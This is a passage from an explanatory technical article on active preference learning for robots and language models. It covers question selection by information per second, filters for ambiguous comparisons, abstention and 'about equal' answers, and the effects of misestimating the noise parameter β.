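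The right rule depends on what is scarce. If a survey has room for a fixed number of questions, seconds hardly matter and A is better. If the respondent has exactly one minute, five questions like A would provide 3.65 bits and 15 like B would provide 4.8, assuming later questions are as informative as the first. If the respondent could stop at any time and do something else, the rule should include a penalty for each second.

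The time counted for each question also has to include any delay, such as loading. If the robot needs more than 2.2 seconds to load each question, A provides more information per second than B. A learner that ignores this delay will ask too many short questions. In an extreme case, a question that provides 0.05 bits in half a second beats both A and B, but few people would enjoy answering a long series of them. Information per second also provides no stopping rule, because a question's score is never negative.

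If people take longer to decide between nearly equal options, maximising information per second instead of per question favours somewhat easier questions. In the earlier problem of measuring a single weight from choices alone, the most informative question was one the respondent would answer correctly 92% of the time. Dividing the Fisher information by the mean decision time from the drift-diffusion model raises that figure to 95%. The increase is smaller if respondents spend most of their time reading or watching the options.

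### Choosing between types of question

*Beyond Labels* (Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses information per second to choose the type of question as well as the items. In its main example, a program learns to classify words as positive or negative. It can ask a person to label one word, to pick and label the most positive or most negative word in a list, or to rank the whole list and mark the last positive word. The table gives the results for lists of four words, with total times calculated from the other columns.

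| Type of question | Most information one answer can provide | Time per answer | Answers needed for 75% accuracy | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 bit | 4.4 s | 1,310 | 95 minutes |
| Pick and label one of four | 3 bits | 6.5 s | 468 | 51 minutes |
| Rank four and mark the last positive word | 6.9 bits | 17.3 s | 191 | 55 minutes |

Ranking needs by far the fewest answers, but picking one word takes slightly less time overall. (The 24 possible orders and five places for the mark make 120 possible answers, or 6.9 bits. The paper gives about 4.3 bits, which does not match its own formula.) Selecting questions by information per second reduced the learning time by more than 57% compared with asking only for labels.

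The response times come from people in a crowdsourced study, but the answers come from simulated annotators built from crowdsourced ratings of words. The timing model predicts response time from the type of question and the number of words, but not from which words are in the list. It therefore accounts for the effort of ranking but not for the difficulty of near ties, and predicts that choosing between two almost equally positive words takes as long as choosing between "wonderful" and "terrible".

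### Extra weight on the respondent's uncertainty

Bıyık and colleagues mention another possible change as a subject for further research. A designer could multiply the respondent's average uncertainty, which information gain subtracts, by a number λ greater than 1. The score then equals

G − (λ − 1) × average H(answer given w)

so this rule also subtracts a cost, with a price of λ − 1 for each bit of the respondent's uncertainty. It requires no data on response times, but it measures difficulty only through the noise model. If the logit model is wrong about a trade-off between four features, the extra weight doesn't correct it.

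A λ that is even slightly too large can make the learner choose a useless question over an informative one. In the earlier train example, where the learner started with a range of £0 to £20 for the value of half an hour, the first question had a predicted entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.74 came from the traveller's uncertainty. Its score is negative for any λ above 1.35. A choice between two identical trains with very different prices scores about zero, because the learner and the traveller are both sure of the answer. With λ = 1.5, the learner would therefore choose this useless question over one that provides 0.26 bits. For the later question, with a range of £5 to £7, any λ above 1.004 has this effect.

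### CLARIFY

A filter removes pairs that the respondent probably cannot tell apart and lets another rule choose among the rest. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for robots that learn from a fixed collection of recorded movements. A person watches two short clips and either picks the better one or skips the question. The choices are used to train a reward model, which is then used to train a policy, the program that controls the robot.

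CLARIFY uses the skipped questions to learn which clips are hard to compare. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers called an embedding, which one can think of as a point in space. The network learns by contrastive learning, which moves some pairs of points closer together and others further apart. Two quantities that it minimises matter most here:

- The ambiguity loss is the average distance between clips in skipped pairs minus the average distance between clips in answered pairs.
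- The quadrilateral loss uses two answered questions at a time. It moves the two preferred clips closer together, does the same with the two rejected clips, and moves each preferred clip away from the rejected clip in the other question.

The ambiguity loss uses only whether the person could choose, while the quadrilateral loss also uses which clip they preferred. Pairing questions this way gives many more training examples, since 1,000 answered questions make almost 500,000 pairs.

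To select the next question, the program first uses rejection sampling. It draws candidate pairs and keeps each one with a probability that depends on the distance between the pair's embeddings. To set these probabilities, it estimates the share of clear answers at each distance and averages two sets of weights. One is proportional to the clear share minus the unclear share (or zero if this is negative), and the other to the clear share divided by the unclear share. For example, if people give clear answers in 40%, 60% and 90% of cases at three equally common distances, these distances make up about 3%, 17% and 80% of the pairs it keeps. From these, the program picks the pairs on which several reward models disagree most.

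Mu and colleagues tested CLARIFY on seven tasks for a robot arm and two in which simulated bodies walk or run. A script that knew the true reward answered the questions. It skipped a question if the two clips' rewards differed by less than 50% of the average reward for a clip of that length, and otherwise always picked the better clip. CLARIFY had the best average result of six methods on all nine tasks, and on eight when the researchers raised the threshold for skipping to 70%. These experiments therefore cover only the case where difficulty depends solely on the difference in reward and leads to skipped questions but never to wrong answers.

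The script could answer a much larger share of the questions from CLARIFY than from OPRL, an earlier method that picks the pairs with the most disagreement but has no filter.

| Task | CLARIFY | Basic reward model | OPRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 76% | 47% | 32% |
| Hammering | 63% | 50% | 13% |
| Sweeping | 69% | 37% | 26% |
| Walking | 47% | 36% | 16% |

In another test, CLARIFY turned the dial successfully 60% of the time after 100 questions, about as often as a baseline did after 2,000. The paper calls this baseline the basic reward model, but the baseline's average scores with 1,000 questions match OPRL's in the main comparison.

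Mu and colleagues also asked people to judge the walking task, with 100 questions in each of three runs per method. People could choose in 63% of cases with CLARIFY and 53% with OPRL, a much smaller gap than with the script. Accuracy differed more. When people chose, they agreed with the true reward 87% of the time with CLARIFY and 67% with OPRL. Per 100 questions, that is about 55 correct answers and 8 wrong ones with CLARIFY, compared with 36 correct and 18 wrong with OPRL. The robot trained with CLARIFY also earned a higher average reward, 421 compared with 266. With only three runs per method, this is limited but direct evidence that a filter can improve people's answers and the behaviour learned from them.

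Respondents may skip a question because the two clips look alike, or because they show very different movements whose advantages balance. CLARIFY's ambiguity loss moves the clips closer together in both cases, so the method will tend to avoid both kinds of pair later, even though near ties between very different movements can be very informative.

### DAPPER

A filter can only choose from existing pairs. In the usual training loop, the program updates one policy slightly after each round of questions, so its new movements resemble the old ones. Kadokawa and colleagues designed DAPPER to produce movements that are easier to compare. After every ten questions, it trains a new policy from scratch and keeps the old ones. Each question compares a movement from the newest policy with one from an older policy.

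A second neural network, the discriminator, learns from "can't decide" answers to predict whether a person could choose between two movements. DAPPER uses this prediction when it trains a policy, through the combined reward

0.4 × (learned preference reward) + 0.6 × (average predicted chance of telling the movement from those of earlier policies)

It also uses the prediction to select the older policy for each question, with probability proportional to exp(α × predicted chance). But the paper gives α as 0.001, and the predicted chance is between 0 and 1, so the easiest comparison would be at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the hardest. If the program follows the published formula, this selection is practically random, and the benefit must come from training the policies to be different.

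In DAPPER's main experiments, a simulated annotator had a target for the robot's body height and tilt and picked the movement closer to it. If the two movements' errors differed by less than a threshold, the annotator could not decide. Kadokawa and colleagues took thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 from their small test with people. DAPPER needed the fewest questions at all three. At 0.4, a version without the reward for being distinguishable needed over three times as many, and the methods that used a single policy did not reach the target within 2,000 questions.

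This annotator never picks the wrong movement, whereas participants in the human test were sometimes wrong about pairs they thought they could judge. Easier questions explain only part of DAPPER's advantage. Even with a threshold of zero, where the annotator can answer everything, DAPPER learned faster than the basic single-policy method because its movements were more varied. With very high thresholds, the annotator could distinguish too few pairs for DAPPER to learn.

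### Info-Synth

In the logit model for a user with a favourite speed, answers become steadily more reliable as two speeds move further apart around a fixed midpoint. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that very different options are also hard to compare because people lose a common basis for judging them. They propose a noise model in which moderate distances are best, and a method, Info-Synth, that constructs questions for this model.

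Their model represents a user's ideal as a point w and assumes that the user prefers whichever option is closer. If p and q are the two options, let P = |w − p|² and Q = |w − q|² be their squared distances from the ideal. The user perceives each squared distance with a random error whose standard deviation is σ₀ times that squared distance. The probability of choosing p is then

F((Q − P) / (σ₀ √(P² + Q²)))

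where F is the logistic curve. The table applies this to the plate-carrying robot, for a user whose favourite speed is 6 m/s. For the logit model, utility falls by 0.1 times the squared gap from the favourite and β is 1. For Info-Synth's model, σ₀ is 0.5.

| Speeds offered | Picks the better speed, logit model | Picks the better speed, Info-Synth's model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1 m/s | 51% | 63% |
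| 4 or 6 m/s | 60% | 88% |
| 3 or 7 m/s | 69% | 85% |
| 0 or 10 m/s | 88% | 73% |

The best answers come from pairs of speeds that are a moderate distance apart. If the speeds are close together, Q − P is small compared with the noise. If they are far apart, both are far from the favourite, so the noise in each is large.

Info-Synth uses this model to calculate a question directly instead of scoring a large pool. It assumes a roughly normal posterior and centres the two options on the learner's best guess, so each answer has a predicted probability of 50%. The options lie along the direction in which the learner is most uncertain about the ideal. A numerical search finds the distance between them that would make the user's answers most predictable if the ideal were known. An approximation places each option the square root of the total variance away from the best guess. With one feature,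 this is one standard deviation on either side, so a learner that estimates the favourite speed at 5 ± 1 m/s asks the user to compare 4 and 6 m/s.

The approximation reveals a weakness in the noise model. Multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the noise scales with the differences. Once the learner has narrowed the favourite to 5 ± 0.001 m/s, it asks about 4.999 and 5.001, and the model predicts answers as reliable as those about 4 and 6, even though nobody could see the difference. Nadagouda and colleagues motivate the model with the observation that people struggle to choose between nearly identical items, but it treats two options as hard to compare only when the gap between them is small relative to their distance from the ideal.

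In an older alternative from *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, reliability decays with distance. For a given midpoint and direction, answers are most reliable when the options are half a unit apart, however narrow the posterior becomes. This avoids questions about differences too small to perceive, but the designer has to know which unit matches human perception.

In tests with synthetic data, Info-Synth estimated users' ideals more accurately than random questions and an earlier method that also constructs its questions. Info-Synth and the earlier method performed about equally at a noise level of σ₀ = 0.001, but Info-Synth was clearly better at 0.1. Nadagouda and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier method was an imperfect baseline because it was designed for a different noise model.

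When only a fixed set of items is available, the learner has to replace the calculated question with an existing pair. Replacing each calculated option with its nearest item can change the pair's midpoint or direction. Nadagouda and colleagues instead shortlist pairs by how closely they match the calculated question as a whole, then compute the information gain only for these. For one user in a dataset of preferences between text summaries, this method predicted choices about as well as scoring every pair and took much less time. Info-Synth also tuned the controller of a simulated wheeled robot with fewer questions than random selection.

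These experiments measure how quickly the estimates improve under different ways of choosing questions. They do not test whether people make more errors on very different options than on moderately different ones. Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that differences make a choice hard when they conflict, and large differences do not always conflict.

### The case against easy questions

An easy question can repeat something the learner already knows. Mu and colleagues tested this by changing CLARIFY to choose the pairs that people were most likely to find clear, instead of keeping its usual mixture. The success rate fell from 78% to 61% for turning the dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping. They suspect that the clearest pairs were too similar to one another. The loss is large, although the answers came from the script, so the test could not capture any benefit from people making fewer mistakes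 on easier questions.

The comparison between OPRL and the basic reward model also suggests that a method can learn more from a few answers to well-chosen questions than from many answers to easy ones. OPRL asked the most unclear questions of the methods in the earlier table, yet it succeeded in 15% of attempts at the hammering task, compared with 0.1% for the basic model, and in 61% of attempts at sweeping, compared with 23%. OPRL also combines several reward models, which may explain part of the improvement.

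Avoiding near ties also leaves fine distinctions unlearned. Suppose the learner has narrowed the value of half an hour on a train to between £5 and £7. If a filter then removes further questions about half-hour delays because the traveller's answers would be close to guesses, the learner settles on £6. Its error is at most £1, which hardly matters for half-hour delays. But if it later uses the same weights to choose between journeys that differ by five hours, the error can reach £10. Unless the learner can ask about larger time differences, it has to ask hard questions repeatedly or accept the remaining error.

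Developers of language models face a related decision about which of the answers they have already collected to use for training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, adjusts a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. Some developers discard pairs whose responses received similar ratings. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this wastes useful data.

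Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 pairs of responses, into three groups by the difference between the two responses' ratings, and trained a model on 5,000 pairs from each group. DPO worked best on pairs with large differences and worst on pairs with small ones. One possible reason is that DPO can lower the probability of both responses when they are nearly the same. For the pairs with small differences, they then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate the preferred response and ignores the rejected one. The difficult pairs improved the model when used this way after DPO on the easier pairs. Their method, MixDPO, treats 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5 as difficult. They report that it consistently outperformed DPO on three benchmarks.

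The study does not show that near ties are good questions to ask people. Language models both rated the responses and judged the results, so a person would not necessarily find a choice hard just because the ratings were close. Supervised fine-tuning also makes little use of the comparison. If two responses are almost equally good, imitating either one should help about as much, so the benefit probably comes from the text of the response rather than from knowing which one was better. Pang and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Xu and colleagues in which discarding difficult pairs made DPO worse on tasks that test truthfulness, so even for DPO the best way to handle these pairs may depend on the task.

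## Letting people skip, grade or choose their questions

The selection rules above are meant to predict which comparisons a respondent will find hard. An interface can also let the respondent report the difficulty, for example with a button marked "about equal". A traveller who finds two trains equally good can then say so instead of choosing at random.

### A threshold for noticing differences

To learn from "about equal", the learner needs to know how likely that answer is. Bıyık and colleagues use a model that Krishnan proposed in 1977. As in the logit model, the respondent perceives the utility difference d = U(A) − U(B) with a random error. They pick an option only if it seems better by more than δ, the minimum perceivable difference, and otherwise answer "about equal". With β = 1, the probabilities are

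P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − d))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + d))

P("about equal") = 1 − P(A) − P(B) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(A) × P(B)

If δ is zero, nobody answers "about equal" and the model is the ordinary logit. The table uses δ = 1, and its last two columns give the Fisher information about d.

| Utility difference d | Picks A | "About equal" | Picks B | Information without the button | Information with the button |
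|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 46% | 27% | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 12% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 88% | 10% | 2% | 0.045 | 0.105 |

The "about equal" button adds only 15% to the information from a question when the two options are tied, but more than doubles it at a difference of 3. Like response times, it helps most on easy questions, because the chance of answering "about equal" still depends on the size of the difference even when people almost always choose the same option.

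The factor exp(2δ) − 1 is the same for every hypothesis about the weights, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. An "about equal" answer therefore changes the posterior exactly as one choice of A and one choice of B would. Suppose the learner assigns equal probability to d being −3, 0 or 3. An "about equal" answer raises the probability that d = 0 to 70%. Without the button, that probability stays at 33% whichever option the respondent picks. The expected information gain is 0.63 bits with the button and 0.48 without.

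With the third answer, one comparison can give the learner up to 1.58 bits of information instead of 1 bit, but a comparison between identical options still gives none.

### Different thresholds and avoided effort

People differ in how readily they call two options equal. When the utility difference d is 3, someone with δ = 3 calls the options equal half the time, while someone with δ = 1 does so 10% of the time. If the learner assumes δ = 1 for both people, it will estimate the first person's utility difference as 1.2 instead of 3, even with unlimited answers.

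The learner can avoid this by estimating δ for each person. The log-odds of picking A are d − δ and those of picking B are −d − δ, so half their difference is d and half their sum is −δ. If someone picks A 50% of the time and B 12% of the time, the log-odds are 0 and −2, so d and δ are both 1. In practice, a learner would fit δ and the weights together across many questions, which takes more answers from each person than fitting the weights alone.

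Respondents may also press the "about equal" button to avoid thinking. If someone with δ = 1 does this on 20% of questions, a true difference of 3 looks like 1.9. If the same person had no button and clicked at random on 20% of questions, the difference would look like 1.8. The button therefore does no extra harm if people are equally careless with and without it. But it could make carelessness more tempting, because "about equal" looks like a considered answer.

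A separate skip button also lets people decline to answer. If they skip because they are tired or distracted, and do so equally often whatever the options are, the learner can ignore the skipped questions without biasing its estimates.

### Skipped questions

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, added a skip button when they moved from artificial answers to real people. They first trained a robot's reward model on ten earlier tasks, so a new task needed about a twentieth of the usual number of questions, few enough for a person to answer. The program picked pairs of short clips on which several versions of the reward model disagreed most. People often thought these clips looked identical, because the models could disagree over differences in the robot's joint positions that were too slight for a person to judge.

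Besides letting people skip questions, Hejna and Sadigh asked more random questions and trained the robot for longer between rounds, but people still made mistakes. The random questions may not have been much less informative. In tests with artificial answers, picking questions by disagreement helped in some tasks, such as opening a drawer, and made no difference in others.

Many learners discard skipped questions. If people skip near ties, this has several drawbacks:

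- The learner loses the evidence that the two options are close.
- The posterior stays the same after a skip, so the same question still has the highest score. The program has to remove it from the pool, and may then ask one that is almost identical.
- Respondents seem more reliable than they are. If people with δ = 1 skip instead of answering "about equal", 81% of those who do choose at a difference of 1 pick the better option. An ordinary logit model would read this as a difference of 1.4.

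However, a learner needs a model of why people skip before it can learn from a skip. B-Pref, a benchmark published by Lee, Smith and colleagues in 2021, tests learning methods on scripted teachers that imitate human weaknesses. One kind of teacher skips a question if both robot clips earn less than a threshold reward, as a person might when neither shows anything useful. Another kind calls the clips equally good if their rewards differ by less than a threshold, and the learner records a 50/50 preference.

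In B-Pref, a skip means that both movements are poor, whereas the script that Mu and colleagues used to test CLARIFY skips near ties. A learner that treated every skip as a near tie would misinterpret skips from a person who skips because both movements are poor.

Skips can also waste money when the judge is an AI model. *SPEAR* (2026) describes robots that learn from the judgements of vision-language models, which often abstain when two movements look alike. Each query is expensive, and the robot learns nothing from an abstention. *SPEAR* therefore multiplies a pair's informativeness by the predicted chance that the model can tell the movements apart. This score suits a learner that discards abstentions, which gains information only from answers. If the learner could also use abstentions, the score would undervalue hard questions.

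### When abstentions save questions

In theory, abstentions can guide a learner to the point where a respondent is indifferent. In 2016, Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi studied labellers who make more mistakes and abstain more often near a boundary, such as the discount at which a traveller is indifferent between two trains. Whether learning from abstentions reduces the number of questions depends on how sharply the abstention rate changes near the boundary.

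Suppose the traveller's chance of answering is proportional to x, the distance between the discount and the indifference point, and that when they do answer, their accuracy exceeds 50% by an amount also proportional to x. A learner that uses only the choices needs about 1/x² answers to find out which side of the indifference point the discount is on. Only a share x of its questions get an answer, so it has to ask about 1/x³ questions.

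A learner that counts abstentions can compare how often the traveller answers at different discounts. A discount twice as far from the indifference point gets twice as many answers. The learner can detect this difference with 95% reliability after about eight answers at the nearer discount, which takes about 8/x questions. Halving the error then requires twice as many questions instead of eight times as many.

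This advantage disappears if people often pick an option even when the two are equally good. In Krishnan's model with δ = 1, they do so 54% of the time, and the chance of "about equal" falls only from 46.2% to 46.1% as the utility difference rises from 0 to 0.1. The number of questions therefore still grows as 1/x², and the "about equal" button reduces it by about 13%. If the abstention rate is the same for all questions, abstentions provide no information, and a rate of 50% doubles the number of questions.

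The little human evidence available seems to fit Krishnan's model better. In the robot test by Kadokawa and colleagues, participants still chose an option in about 40% of cases at the smallest distances, though the test cannot show what happens very close to a tie.

Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*, let the learner, rather than the respondent, abstain. Their learner sorts items into two classes, such as photographs of healthy and sick patients, and can also ask which of two patients looks healthier. The error rate of the answers approaches 50% as two items get closer, and repeating a question always gives the same answer, so a majority vote can't correct the errors. The learner instead compares each item with many others to find a set it can order reliably. It may decline to classify a small share of items, and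 with high probability it makes no mistakes on the rest. A preference learner built this way could leave two journeys unranked when they are too similar to order reliably.

### Asking which comparison is easier

An "about equal" answer identifies near ties, but respondents can also grade how strong their preferences are. *ResponseRank*, by Kaufmann and colleagues, describes a method by Wilde and colleagues in which people move a slider between −1 and 1, and the learner treats its position as proportional to the utility difference. In another method, by Jansen and colleagues, people label the strength of each preference. Both methods need people to use the scale consistently, but two people may label equally strong preferences differently, one as "slight" and the other as "clear".

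*Comparing Comparisons* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids a scale by using a "distinguishability query". The respondent sees two pairs of robot movements, says which pair is easier to tell apart, and then picks the better movement in that pair. They never have to judge the harder pair.

Knowing which of two utility differences is larger can settle decisions that a ranking alone cannot. Suppose a user ranks three outcomes as best, middle and worst, and the robot can either produce the middle one for certain or take a 50/50 gamble between the other two. The gamble is better if the best outcome beats the middle one by more than the middle one beats the worst. If the user finds it easier to choose between best and middle than between middle and worst, this suggests the robot should gamble.

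A learner can estimate the same thing from errors in ordinary comparisons, but slowly. If the differences are 2 and 1, respondents pick the better option 88% and 73% of the time under the logit model with β = 1. It takes about 36 answers to each comparison, or 73 in total, to identify the larger difference with 95% reliability. To calculate how many distinguishability queries this would take, one can use the likelihood

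P(pair 1 is easier, then A) = 1/(1 + exp(−γ(|d₁| − |d₂|))) × 1/(1 + exp(−d₁))

where d₁ and d₂ are the utility differences in the two pairs and γ says how reliably the respondent judges which is larger. This is a simple illustration, not necessarily the formula Feng and colleagues use. With γ = 1, each query has a 73% chance of identifying the larger difference, so a majority of 11 would be right 95% of the time. Each query shows up to four movements, however, and people may be worse at judging ease than at choosing.

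Feng and colleagues select queries by trading off how informative each one is against how easy it is. The two goals can conflict because "which pair is easier?" can itself be hard to answer. If the options differ by 3 in one pair and by 2.9 in the other, the respondent will choose reliably within either pair but can only guess which pair is easier.

Feng and colleagues report faster learning from less data on standard benchmarks, particularly in classical control tasks, where strength of preference matters most. According to the plain-language summary of *Comparing Comparisons*, the questions were also easier for people to answer than those of earlier methods.

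The main weakness is that ease depends on more than strength of preference. Suppose one pair of flats differs only by £20 in rent, while another has four conflicting differences that add up to a net advantage of £60. Shubatt and Yang's results suggest that most people would find the first pair easier. The learner would then infer a stronger preference in the first pair, although the utility difference is only a third as large.

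*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) collects judgments of preference strength directly. An annotator sees two pairs of language model responses, with the better response in each pair already marked, and says which preference is stronger. The instructions, written for a language model acting as the annotator, define a stronger preference as one where the chosen response is clearly better. This wording should make the annotator less likely to confuse strength with ease, but the annotator has to assess both pairs, including the harder one.

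An earlier method, from *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (Cui and Sato, 2020), uses judgements of difficulty to classify items. It asks people which of two items is harder to classify, and runs a tournament to find the hardest ones, which mark the boundary between the classes. To classify any other item, people say whether it is more likely to be positive than each of the hardest items, and the majority answer decides its label. According to the theory, about 35 hard items are enough when up to 40% of these comparisons are wrong. The method labels the hardest items themselves at random, which adds few errors when they are a tiny share of the data.

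### Making the same comparison easier

Some comparisons are hard mainly because people have to read and remember a lot. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface for comparing two long responses from a language model. The interface splits each response into short claims, fades the less relevant ones, and links similar claims across the two responses. Annotators can then look for differences without holding both texts in memory.

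In a crowdsourced study with 160 participants, the interface raised accuracy by 4.7% on average (p < 0.05), and by 6.4% when participants were unsure of their answer (p < 0.01), but answers took 18 seconds longer. If accuracy rose from 65% to 69.7%, for example, each answer would provide about 75% more information. The interface would then provide more information per second only if ordinary comparisons took longer than about 24 seconds.

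"Accuracy" here means agreement with the most popular choice in Anthropic's dataset of human preferences, so the study cannot show whether participants expressed their own preferences more faithfully. Splitting a text into claims also draws attention to its facts, and Shi and colleagues say the interface is poorly suited to judging coherence, tone or style. A reader who prefers the warmer of two answers might therefore choose differently after seeing them as lists of claims.

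Another approach shows people many options at once and lets them choose what to compare. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests a display of a simulated robot's possible movements. Users can explore the whole collection, review earlier comparisons, and state that they prefer one group of movements to another. When a user prefers one group of five to another group of five, the learner gets 25 pairwise preferences.

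The interactive version produced better behaviour than ordinary pairwise comparisons in all six test environments. A version in which the program chose the groups outperformed pairwise comparisons in four. The interactive version also outperformed the program-chosen groups in four environments, although its users provided fewer preferences. This may be because people who can explore pick comparisons that matter for the behaviour they want to teach.

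The robots performed up to 60% better than with pairwise comparisons, according to *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, an article by FCAI, the Finnish research centre behind the study. Participants felt that the interactive display was more efficient but harder to use. The study had a limited number of participants.

Group comparisons can hide near ties. If the average utilities of two groups differ by 1, and utilities within each group have a standard deviation of 1, about 24% of the pairs have the opposite order. About six of the 25 preferences would then be wrong even if the user judged the groups correctly. The learner would also be overconfident if it treated them as 25 independent answers, because they all come from one decision.

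## What a wrong noise level does to questions and conclusions

A learner also becomes overconfident if it assumes respondents are more reliable than they are. To isolate this problem, suppose people answer exactly as the logit model predicts and only the learner's value of β is wrong. The learner uses β both to interpret each answer and to choose the next question, so the error can harm both.

### Interpreting an answer

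In the household robot example, the user either likes speed (a weight of +1) or dislikes it (−1), and compares two movements that differ by 1 m/s. The user's real β is 1, so they pick the worse movement 27% of the time. When they do, their answer should shift the odds toward the wrong sign by a factor of e¹, or 2.7. A learner that assumes β = 5 shifts them by a factor of e⁵, or 148. If it thought both signs equally likely beforehand, it is now 99.3% sure of the wrong one, when it should be 73% sure.

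Further independent answers still correct this mistake. Each answer multiplies the odds of the sign it supports by 148, so the learner favours whichever sign has more answers, as it would with any positive β. The first harm is therefore overconfidence, which matters when a decision depends on how sure the learner is. The table shows what happens if the learner stops asking once it is at least 95% sure.

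| Assumed β (real β = 1) | Lead needed to stop | Average number of answers | Learner's stated confidence | How often it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15 answers | 32 | 95% | almost always |
| 1 | 3 answers | 6 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 1 answer | 1 | 99.3% | 73% |

The learner that assumes β = 5 stops after one answer and is wrong 27% of the time. The learner that assumes β = 0.2 gets the sign right but asks more than five times as many questions as it needs.

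Repetition stops helping only when β grows without limit. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that each answer then becomes a constraint that the weights have to satisfy. A single mistaken answer therefore rules out the true weights permanently.

### Choosing a question

A learner that assumes too high a β overestimates how reliably the user can choose between nearly equal options. For a contrast of 0.5 m/s, a learner that assumes β = 5 expects the user to pick the better movement 92% of the time and calculates an information gain of 0.61 bits. The user actually picks it 62% of the time, so the answer provides 0.04 bits.

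If the learner's β is too low, it asks for larger contrasts than it needs. This is harmless if it only has to find the sign of the weight, but not if it has to estimate the weight's size, for which the best question is again one where β times the utility difference is about 2.4. The next table applies this rule with different values of β, for a learner that correctly estimates the weight to be close to 1.

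| Assumed β (real β = 1) | Contrast the learner chooses | Chance of a right answer | Fisher information, compared with the best question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | over 99.99% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 99% | 43% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 92% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.2 | 77% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.48 | 62% | 12% |

For choosing questions of this kind, underestimating β is worse than overestimating it by the same factor. Always assuming a low β would therefore be a mistake here, though the available options often limit how large a contrast the learner can ask for.

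### When the weights absorb the error

Both examples fix the size of the weight in advance. If the learner can estimate it freely, most of the problem disappears. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the weights, so a learner that wrongly assumes β = 5 will, with enough answers, estimate a weight of 0.2 instead of 1. The product is then correct, so all its predictions are too, and its next question has the right contrast, since 2.4/(5 × 0.2) = 2.4. But until it has enough answers, a strong prior on the size of the weight will keep its estimate of the product close to the wrong value.

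Choices reveal only the product, so β is not identifiable from them. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) proves this for choices between gambles, and *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity in inferring players' rewards from their moves in a game.

β becomes identifiable once something else sets the unit of utility. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* gives the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. β is then the log-odds that the person picks the best outcome over the worst. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), the options come with payments of known size, so the weight on payments gives β per unit of money. This is the same convention as fixing the weight on cost at −1. In both cases, β measures reliability relative to something the person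 cares about. Somebody to whom a pound matters more will seem more rational.

Some robotics methods fix the length of the weight vector at one, which also sets a unit. The squares of the weights then have to add up to 1, so the learner can no longer rescale them to compensate for an error in β. Suppose a user's weights on speed and height are 0.8 and 0.6, and the real β is 1. In one question, the two movements differ only in speed, by one unit, and the user picks the better one 69% of the time. In another, they differ only in height, by one unit, and the user picks the better one 65% of the time. The learner gets an unlimited and equal number of answers to both questions.

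| Assumed β | Estimated weight on speed | Estimated weight on height | Ratio (true value 1.33) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 5.9 |

With β = 5, weights of 0.16 and 0.12 would explain the answers perfectly, but their length is 0.2 and the learner requires a length of one. The learner can at best explain one question fairly well and put nearly all the remaining length into the other weight. More data will not help. A method that only limits the length to at most one would avoid this particular error, because it could choose 0.16 and 0.12.

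The ratio would also be correct if the questions covered all directions evenly, because the errors would cancel. But an active learner doesn't spread its questions evenly, so it is less protected against a wrong β than a learner that asks random questions.

When the length is fixed, the effect of a default of β = 1 therefore depends on the units of the features. If a designer records speed in kilometres per hour instead of metres per second, a difference of 1 m/s becomes 3.6, and the predicted probability that a user with a weight of 1 on speed picks the better movement rises from 73% to 97%.

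### Is it safer to underestimate β?

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) studied these questions with simulated and real users in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*. They note that earlier researchers usually left β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, or picked a single value by rule of thumb. They tested on a 10 × 10 grid of tiles in four colours, where a moving agent earns a different reward for each colour. The length of the vector of four rewards was fixed at one, so a wrong β could distort the result.

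The simulated users compared pairs of paths, gave demonstrations by steering the agent, and gave emergency stops by watching the agent and deciding when to halt it. The learner estimated the rewards from five pieces of feedback, all of one type, on randomly chosen questions. Ghosal and colleagues measured regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random movement that an agent loses by following the estimated rewards.

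A learner that first fitted β to the user's behaviour did almost as well as one that knew the true value. A learner that used the default β of 1 did much worse when users were noisier than this value implied. When users were more reliable than it implied, the estimated rewards were less accurate but regret hardly increased. An agent can still take the right path if the learner knows which colours are better but not by how much.

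Ghosal and colleagues explain this asymmetry with three propositions:

- If the user never makes mistakes, the true rewards have the highest likelihood whatever β the learner assumes.
- The learner becomes more confident as the assumed β increases.
- If the user makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true rewards falls exponentially as the assumed β increases.

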